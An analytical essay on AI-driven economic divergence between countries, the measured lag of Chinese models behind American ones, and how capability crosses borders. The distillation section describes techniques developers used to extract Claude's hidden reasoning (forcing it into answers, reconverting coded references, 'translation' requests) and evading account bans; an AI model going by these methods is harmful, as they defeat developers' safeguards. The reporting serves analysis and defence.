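Suppose one country has 60 percent of world output and grows at 6 percent a year, while the other has 40 percent and grows at 4 percent. Suppose also that each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. The first country starts 1.5 times as large as the second. It is 2.25 times as large after ten years, six times after 15 years and 51 times after 16.5 years. The equation gives the first country infinite output two months later, so it can describe only part of the growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

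Trade weakens the argument. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to outgrow everyone else alone, the other countries could trade with one another and grow faster. It would need more than half of world output to prevent this. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could give it that share, and the United States and its allies together already have it. No country makes everything it needs, and Davidson supposes that cutting off trade could temporarily reduce a country's output to a third of its previous level. A country might accept that if economies were doubling every year or faster.

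Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. AI workers would be most valuable when combined with factories, materials and human workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to a German manufacturer, for example, and the new machines would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made America richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls against authoritarian countries.

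Some diffusion might also stop by itself. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI replaced human researchers, because no people would know the secrets. Diffusion through products and services sold abroad would continue.

### How strong the research feedback is in 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether AI already improves itself fast enough to keep accelerating. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute. This requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

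- the percentage improvement in algorithms from each 1 percent of extra research effort
- the proportional rise in research effort from each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the number of ECI points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient

The first is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent a point.

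No one has measured the second number directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Reaching that threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain.

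The true figure could be on either side of the threshold. It could be lower than the 9 percent estimate, because engineers probably overestimate their gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2 to 4 percent a point. But the threshold could also be lower. One estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the first number doubles and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate.

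AI companies are using more AI in their research. Anthropic reports, according to Cunningham and colleagues, that each of its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers on research decisions 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. But code and compute are inputs to research. Evidence of acceleration would be clearer if the top ECI score rose much faster than its recent average of 14 points a year without a matching rise in compute or staff.

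The feedback could also stall. Faster coding helps less if researchers must wait for compute to run experiments, or if models need data that AI can't produce. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first on tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A country could then pull far ahead in programming without a comparable gain in income.

Limited compute could widen the gap as well as slow progress. In an extreme version of the model, better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them, so the leader would gain more from automated research than a follower short of chips.

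### Weak points in the RAND model

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work, which is not yet true. An appendix relaxes this assumption, but only for cases where AI and people remain fairly good substitutes. If production needed people for some tasks, the number of workers would limit how much AI could add to output, and deploying more AI could not by itself produce a hundredfold income gap.

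The feedbacks also stay constant for 20 years. With λx at 0.5, a 10 percent lead in technology would become a hundredfold lead in under eight years, and by year 20 the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's would have more than 900 digits. Something would have to slow the leader long before then. Sytsma notes that if catch-up became stronger as the gap widened, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size.

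The model also leaves out accidents, loss of control over AI, military action and third countries. RAND (2026) argues in a separate paper that AI's value to a country depends on how much of the benefit remains after accidents, misuse and social disruption. If rapid deployment causes these harms, the leader could lose some of the income that is supposed to extend its lead. A follower that expected to fall behind permanently might also use force or sabotage instead of economic policy.

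### Why the diffusion model reaches a different conclusion

Gan's diffusion acts like a negative λx, but much faster. The 13 percent a month in the example with a six-month lag is equivalent to a λx of about −1.6 a year, while the fastest decay that Sytsma allows is −0.3. Acting alone, Sytsma's fastest decay would halve a gap in 2.3 years, compared with five months for Gan's diffusion.

This difference could determine whether a lead grows. Suppose that 9 percent more research effort per ECI point makes algorithmic progress 9 percent faster. Algorithms now add about 7 points a year, so each point of lead would gain the leader another 0.6 points a year. Diffusion at Gan's rate would remove 1.6 points a year for each point of lead, more than the feedback would add, even at the 15 percent threshold, where it would add 1.1. With an eight-month lag, however, Gan's equation implies that diffusion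 would remove only about 0.9, which is more than the feedback adds at 9 percent but less than it adds at 15 percent. Gan's rate comes from a judgement about China's catch-up time, so the comparison shows only what would have to be measured.

Incomes would not equalise quickly even if technology spread fast. If Gan's rate replaced the technology decay rate in Sytsma's flywheel and hardware was scarce, the gaps would shrink instead of growing, but they would take about 17 years to halve. The follower would have nearly the same technology but far less hardware to run it on.

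The models also measure different things. At its resting level, the gap in Gan's model is equivalent to a lag of

lag = (1 − a/v) ÷ δ

where a is the speed of the follower's own research, v is the leader's speed and δ is the monthly rate of diffusion. If AI doubles both countries' research speeds, the gap in the earlier example grows from 7.5 points to 15, but the lag stays at six months. If only the leader's speed doubles, the gap grows to 17 points and the lag to just under seven months. No matter how fast the leader moves, the lag can't exceed 1 ÷ δ, or 7.6 months.

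A follower could therefore stay a few months behind while the capability gap between the two countries' AI keeps growing. If military or economic power depends on that gap, being only a few months behind does little to help the follower. The lag in months matters more when the leader is deciding how long it can stop before the follower catches up.

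## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The best Chinese models of 2026 are about three to eight months behind the best American ones, according to tests that measure the gap in time. Other reports put the gap at about 3 percent, which sounds as if China had almost caught up, but both figures can be true of the same models.

### What the tests found

Epoch AI used its capabilities index to measure how far Chinese models trailed American ones from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it took the best Chinese score and counted the months since the best American score was last that low, treating scores within a point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. American companies built every model that led the index in those years.

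The four-month average mentioned earlier comes from Epoch AI's separate comparison of open-weight and closed models between January and May 2026, which used a looser rule. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average gap of three months and about 7 points.

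The American government tests AI models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers nine benchmarks in cyber operations, software, science and mathematics, and combines the results into a score that accounts for the difficulty of each problem. Overall, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On cyber tasks alone, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

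CAISI's duties under President Trump's AI Action Plan include assessing adversaries' AI, and it describes itself as a key part of the effort to advance American leadership, so it is not a neutral body. But its results for GLM-5.2 are close to those of organisations without that mission.

One of these is Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has tested the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, ranging in difficulty from technical novice to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

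In the second kind of test, the model must attack a simulated network from start to finish without help. One of these, a company network of about 20 machines, requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was not at the cyber frontier even then. UK AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few such networks, and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of cyber skill.

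UK AISI found an overall lag of four to seven months in cyber skills, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from this result. NDTV nevertheless presented it as a finding about Chinese models in general and did not mention that the tests covered only cyber skills. It quoted a technology executive who said that what took ten months now takes four, and that "soon there won't be a gap at all". He was comparing the top of the old range with the bottom of the new one. The bottom fell from six months to four and the top from ten to seven, so the lag shrank by two or three months.

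Later results give no sign that the lag kept shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, includes a cyber version of the index from 16 October 2026. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 has the top score among open-weight models on that version, which closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The tests differ from UK AISI's, so we can't establish from the two figures that the lag grew. In July, UK AISI said its results could not predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

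GLM-5.2 is the best case for comparing methods, because so many organisations tested it:

| Test | American model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| British short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's benchmarks in all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| British simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
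| Epoch Capabilities Index | a model from November 2025 | nearly 7 months |

Z.ai itself rated the model more favorably, placing its coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most.

A few published figures come with no stated method. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin writes that the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to roughly two or three. The earlier figure agrees with Epoch AI's for early 2024. The later one is lower than any of the independent estimates in the table, and Graylin does not explain how he arrived at it.

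### Why a few percent can be several months

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". According to Business Today, it found that the two countries' models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, reported a similar gap on 5 October, based on scores on LiveBench, a public set of questions, puzzles and tasks. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, he found that the best Chinese model trailed by 15 percent early in the year, 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

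The percentage gap between two models' scores means little unless the scale has a natural zero. In July, Kimi K3 scored 3.2 percent lower than Claude Fable 5 on the Epoch index and lagged by 4.4 months. On the same index, GPT-4 is only 22 percent below Claude Fable 5, although it is more than three years older. A larger percentage gap can also come with a shorter lag. In the data that yaroslavvb took from Artificial Analysis in June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. That gap of 15 percent is almost five times Kimi K3's on the Epoch index, but the lag was a month shorter.

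LiveBench scores have a real zero, but they also have a ceiling, and scores bunch together as they approach it. Suppose that a leader's odds of solving a problem quadruple every year and that the follower always stays six months behind, so that its odds are half the leader's:

| Leader's score | Follower's score | Follower's deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 80% | 67% | 17% |
| 95% | 90% | 5% |

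The deficit shrinks from 33 percent to 5 percent while the lag stays at six months.

Bunching explains only part of the change on LiveBench, where the best American score was 83.4 and DeepSeek's was 81.1. On the same assumptions, a six-month lag at that level would leave a deficit of about 14 percent, so DeepSeek really was close on these tasks. It was not necessarily as close on others. On Epoch AI's furniture assembly benchmark, which tests whether a model understands photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were still about seven months behind in September.

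In CAISI's results, the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the test. On three sets of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored between 95 and 99 percent, and GPT-5.5 led by about one point on average. GPT-5.5 led by an average of 29 points on CAISI's two cyber benchmarks and PortBench, in which a model rewrites software tools in another programming language. An index that weighted all these tests equally would show a small gap, mostly because the three mathematics tests can no longer distinguish between strong models.

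PortBench is also secret, so developers can't train on its problems. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 points on PortBench but by only 6 on SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models repair real software. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. CAISI's results are consistent with that suspicion but don't establish it, because the two tests also require different skills. Claude Opus 4.8, another American model, beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and lost to it by 17 on the secret one.

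SPAR Research checked 194 pairs of published results in March 2026 and found that companies report scores about 5 percentage points higher than independent testers do. This bias did not differ significantly between the two countries, so it cancels out when both scores come from the developers, but not when a Chinese company's own score is compared with an independent score for its American rival. SPAR Research also found that the size of the gap varied nearly fivefold with the choice of measure.

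The budget also affects the comparison. UK AISI gives every model the same number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. One long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the same dollar budget, the Chinese models could have made more attempts and might have got further.

### Comparing countries instead of models

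Open-weight models are a better proxy for China now than they were in 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses an independent benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, found that no open model matched GPT-4 until Llama 3 405B, from the American company Meta, more than a year later. American open models shortened the open-weight lag without bringing China any closer, which may be partly why Epoch AI's average lag was three months for open models up to October 2025 and seven months for China. The looser rule for counting a model as level also explains some of the difference.

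By April 2026 the best open-weight model was Chinese, and using it as a stand-in for the best Chinese model, open or closed, made little difference. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch index, and Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max, released the same day, scored 150.2.

A comparison of the two best models also leaves out the rest of the field. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came sixth on LiveBench in September, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. The best model on each side is what counts for predicting who first reaches a dangerous capability, but the number of strong models is a better guide to whether a country would stay close if its best company failed or stopped.

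### The lag from 2023 to 2026

Chinese models were furthest behind in the spring of 2024. None beat GPT-4 on the Epoch index until May of that year, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Most of that lag disappeared within a year. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 less than a month later, and R1 scored about six points higher than V3. R1 came out four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

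Epoch AI's published scores give a simple measure of the lag from mid-2025 onward. The table shows how long it had been since an American model first matched the best Chinese score, both on the day of each major Chinese release and just before the next one.

| Chinese model | First American model to score as high | Lag on release | Lag before the next model in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, July 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 3.3 months | 9.4 months |
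| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 months | 8.4 months |
| Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months | 7.9 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months | |

The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a model that matches a newer American one, and then it drops by three or four months at once. The Chinese models released between these drops did not score high enough to match a newer American model. The date of a measurement can therefore matter as much as the method. The measured lag would have been nearly eight months on 15 July 2026 and little more than four months a day later.

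Whether Chinese models appear to be steadily catching up depends on the starting date. Their lag on release fell from 5.7 months in January 2026 to 5.0 and then 4.4, but Qwen3 had already come within 3.3 months in July 2025. Averaged over each interval between releases, the lag was 6.4 months, then 7.1, then 6.5, which is roughly level and close to Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025. Between January and July 2026, the best Chinese score rose by about 9 points and the best American score by about 8. The lag's peaks are lower now because Chinese companies make large advances every three months instead of every six.

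The lag fell sharply between the spring of 2024 and early 2025 and has since fluctuated around six or seven months. A one-point error in a score can change the estimated lag by more than a month, as Kimi K3 showed, and three intervals are too few to rule out a slow decline. China has held this position with far less compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

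According to scaling01, the length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a follower seven months behind can complete tasks only about 30 percent as long as the leader's.

A Chinese model can be dangerous even if it trails American ones. Epoch AI reported at the end of October that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

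### Models that outsiders cannot use

All these figures compare what companies have released or have let others test, while a government weighing a pause would care about the best models inside the companies. If American companies hold a model back for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is longer than the measured one:

true lag = measured lag + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

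If the measured lag were six months, the American delay four months and the Chinese delay one month, the true lag would be nine months. If the two delays were equal, the measured lag would be correct, even though every model compared was out of date.

OpenAI's o3 suggests how long the American delay in releasing models might be. The company announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. No Chinese model had beaten it on the Epoch index by the end of 2025, so the lag by then was eight months counting from the release. It was a year counting from the announcement, if the model was already as good when announced as when released.

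Counting American models that aren't released to the public can widen the gap. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, but CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. China's GLM-5.2 scored 21, GPT-5.5 scored 41, the highest of the publicly released models in the comparison, and Mythos Preview scored 57. Including Mythos Preview almost doubles the gap, from 19 points to 36. It makes little difference on PortBench, where Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by only 2 points, and GPT-5.5 did better on hacking puzzles. Graylin argues that GPT-5.5 had already erased Mythos Preview's advantage in cybersecurity. CAISI's results support him on the puzzles but not on building attacks.

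CAISI tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers cannot get these scores even from the public models. Users of Chinese open-weight models face almost no such limit, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards.

Exploit development is also where Kimi K3 falls furthest short of its general ranking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it significantly weaker than the newest American models. According to The Decoder, the two institutes' ExploitBench results were 76 percent for the leading American models, 32 percent for Kimi K3 and 24 percent for GLM-5.2. A country can therefore be four months behind on a general index and much further behind in a skill with direct military uses.

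Outsiders know much less about what Chinese companies hold back. CAISI downloads the published weights of Chinese models and runs them on its own servers, so it cannot test anything a developer has not released. Graylin writes that the Chinese government reviews models before public release, which must add some delay. He also says that neither government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before it became famous in January 2025. If he is right, a Chinese lead in some area could go unnoticed for months, as could a large secret state project.

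A country may also fail to use its lead. The American military can take more than a year to certify a model for classified work, so it gets little from a six-month lead. Graylin cites reports that the military planned operations in Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet when that model was 20 months old.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Two American companies slowed some of their work in the late summer of 2026, which may offer a chance to see what a follower does when the leader slows. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several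 weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again and would resume only once it was confident it had better safeguards.

The United States kept its lead despite the August pauses. According to ABC News, new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had overtaken Kimi K3 by mid-September. The companies had done most of the work on those models before the pauses, so the releases show only that a company can interrupt some of its training for a few weeks and still release a new model.

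The pauses are a poor test of whether China would catch up, because they affected only certain kinds of training at two companies while the rest of the American industry carried on. American models kept coming out, so Chinese developers still had new ones to study and copy. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came very close to the American models on LiveBench in September, but developing a model takes longer than a few weeks, so DeepSeek must have begun before the pauses could have made any difference.

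Even a complete American halt of two weeks would have been too short to show whether Chinese developers get most of their progress from American ones. In the earlier example with a gap of 7.5 points, a follower that gets most of its progress from the leader would gain 0.60 points in that time, and one that does all its own research would gain 0.63, a difference too small for any index to detect. Even after six months, the two followers would be only 2.3 points apart, which is within the margin of error for the score of a model such as Kimi K3.

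OpenAI's September pause would be more informative if it lasted for months and other American companies joined it. Analysts would then need to watch several Chinese developers long enough to see models they began after the halt, and to know whether the American companies had kept improving their own models in private.

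## How frontier capability crosses borders

Chinese companies stay about half a year behind their American rivals with far less compute, which suggests that they learn a good deal from abroad. Gan's model represents all of that learning with one number, δ. But published methods, downloaded models and stolen files spread at very different speeds, and a measure that blocks one may not stop the others.

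### Published methods

A rival can learn how to build something from a paper or technical report, but sometimes the most useful news is that it can be built at all. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months. Epoch AI gives a biology example: within seven months, a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

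A company that knows the leader's methods still has to make them work. Even if it understood them on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy what works.

American companies can also use methods published in China. DeepSeek published MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while generating text, and GRPO, which reduces the compute that reinforcement learning needs. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so the country with more chips can gain more from a method than the country that invented it. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying methods could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

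The leader could slow this channel by publishing less but can't close it. The AI Futures Project points out that rivals learn a lot about a model just by talking to it or reading the document its developer publishes with it.

### Open-weight models

Downloading an open-weight model transfers a finished capability within hours, and the developer can't take it back. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these transfers now go mainly from China to the United States. Perplexity, an American AI search company, lets its subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter. Airbnb's customer service relies on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the American think tank CSIS.

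Chinese models also help to train American ones. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines did the first and largest stage of training its Inkling model itself, then used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage. It could do this legally with an open Chinese model, whereas the owners of GPT and Claude prohibit using their models' answers this way. If Kimi had itself learned from Claude, some American capability may have returned to the United States through Kimi, though nobody has measured how much.

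Only the developers of open models can stop the supply of new ones. An American ban on using Chinese models would deprive American companies of cheap tools without slowing China. Some Chinese companies may soon stop releasing open models themselves. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, notes that Chinese developers seem to be keeping their best models private.

### Distillation

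Distillation originally meant training a student model to match the probability that a teacher model gave to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only the words it generates, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes today's practice as training on synthetic data, meaning text that a stronger model has written.

The most valuable text is the model's reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers. Anthropic hides the full version from customers, so Chinese developers have looked for ways to extract it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several:

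- Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write its reasoning inside the visible answer.
- Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning. They saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.
- Another developer asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

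Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The developers got access through resellers known as transfer stations, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. The developers also bought records of other people's conversations with American models.

OpenAI made a similar complaint in a letter to Congress on 12 February 2026. As Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. Anthropic has published the most detailed counts, in which an exchange is one request and its answer:

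| Date of accusation | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | over 16 million, of which MiniMax over 13 million | before 23 February |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
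| September 2026 | Z.ai | over 3.4 million | June and July |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The June figures come from a letter to two senators, described in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the September totals for DeepSeek and Z.ai.

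The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added. Even if the whole June count fell within the later period, Alibaba would have made over 120 million exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June, a daily rate more than three times its earlier one. Either the accusation did not deter Alibaba or Anthropic had found more of its accounts by then.

Chinese labs can get access to new American models quickly. Anthropic found that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Most of the delay before a new capability reaches a Chinese product comes from the training that follows.

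Alibaba also used Claude to build software for its own research. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and passed off the answers as Kimi's, so anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service at that time might have been testing Claude. CAISI avoids this problem by running the published weights on its own servers.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a stronger claim in September. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names six developers and calls distillation the "critical core" of how they build models. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence, because distillation is cheap enough that a company might do it on a huge scale even if it improved the model only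 modestly.

Some details of the advisory are also hard to accept. It lists GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but R1 came out about seven months before GPT-5. DeepSeek might have used GPT-5 for later versions, but that would not explain the original R1. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away.

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory as groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, the ministry also said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Inkling is an example of such distillation, although Moonshot had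 published the model that Thinking Machines used. Ding adds that Anthropic is a poor champion of intellectual property because it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books.

### How much distillation helps

Chinese developers have more than enough data for distillation. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. The amount of data matters less than how much it improves a model.

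One test used R1 as the teacher and smaller Qwen models as students. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8 percent. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. In a narrow field like this, distillation can save a lot of compute. Across many subjects, Epoch AI roughly guesses that it cuts the compute needed several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap without closing it. If the saving were fourfold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had two fifths of the leader's compute.

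In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the researcher Nathan Lambert expects the benefit of distillation to shrink. He says developers use distilled answers mainly to start off a model's reasoning, especially in a subject new to it. Most of the remaining improvement comes from reinforcement learning, which developers now do much more of. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, and developers of fully open models have often had better results distilling from a smaller one.

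*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that distilled data gives a model an efficient start but is not the main reason for Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent companies and milder for large ones like Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

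Anthropic says its own experiments found large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers collected. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but also the data to test it. The disagreement is partly about two different quantities, how much distillation improves a model early in training and how much it adds to the final score. The first could be large and the second small, because reinforcement learning might have produced the same skills later at a higher cost.

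The security agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. Anthropic's September report somewhat supports Lambert, since only one of its distillation cases involved a model of Fable 5's class.

The agencies recommend identity checks and monitoring for accounts that work around the clock or reach their limits immediately. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), their suggestions for suspected distillers include shortening the model's reasoning and secretly sending requests to a weaker model. These defences would also harm honest customers suspected by mistake.

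Determined developers can get around defences against distillation. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to others. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that the trade in conversation records is especially hard to stop, because the original accounts can be legitimate. Withholding a model works better. Anthropic observed no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. But a company that withholds its best model also loses most of that model's potential customers.

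### Researchers and stolen secrets

Researchers know things that never appear in papers, such as which experiments failed. AI companies hire each other's staff partly to get this knowledge. The AI Futures Project gives such hiring as one reason the leading companies in both countries are within about a year of one another.

The movement of researchers probably helps the United States more than China. Epoch AI finds that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there. No one has measured how much capability moves with them. Keeping researchers apart would also have drawbacks. The AI Futures Project expects that many would quit if their employer moved them to a military base and banned their phones. If the American government drove Chinese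 researchers out, they would take their knowledge to China.

The lagging power can close the gap in a day by stealing a closed model's weights, and can then read the model's reasoning and distil the model without limit. It would still need chips to run the model and would not necessarily know how to train a successor. Stolen training methods are more useful for training a successor, but take longer to turn into a model.

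There is little public evidence of how much theft occurs, because successful thieves and companies whose weights were stolen both have reason to hide it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both American methods and finished models but never quite catches up, though this is only a forecast. Better security is the obvious remedy, and the only one discussed here that would protect unreleased models.

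### Why an old capability gets cheaper

Repeating an achievement takes less compute than the original did. The follower can skip the leader's dead ends, use better methods than the leader had, and train on text generated by stronger models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 trillion trillion operations to train. Its speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that performs similarly on some tests, is 40 trillion trillion.

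Estimates of how fast this happens differ by a factor of twenty, mainly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that, for models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to predict text equally well fell about threefold a year. A later estimate from Epoch AI, based on scores across many benchmarks, is about sixfold a year. Both measure general improvement in methods, which benefits the leader as well as the follower.

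In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, estimated that once some model has reached a particular level of capability, the compute needed to reach that level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. MIRI calls this catch-up progress. The estimate already includes the savings from distillation, so adding them separately would count them twice.

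The difference matters a great deal to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. The table shows how long it would need to match a model that the leader has just trained, if it could devote the same share of its compute to the job:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Follower's compute stays the same | Follower's compute doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 11 months |
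| 6 times | 15 months | 9 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 5 months |

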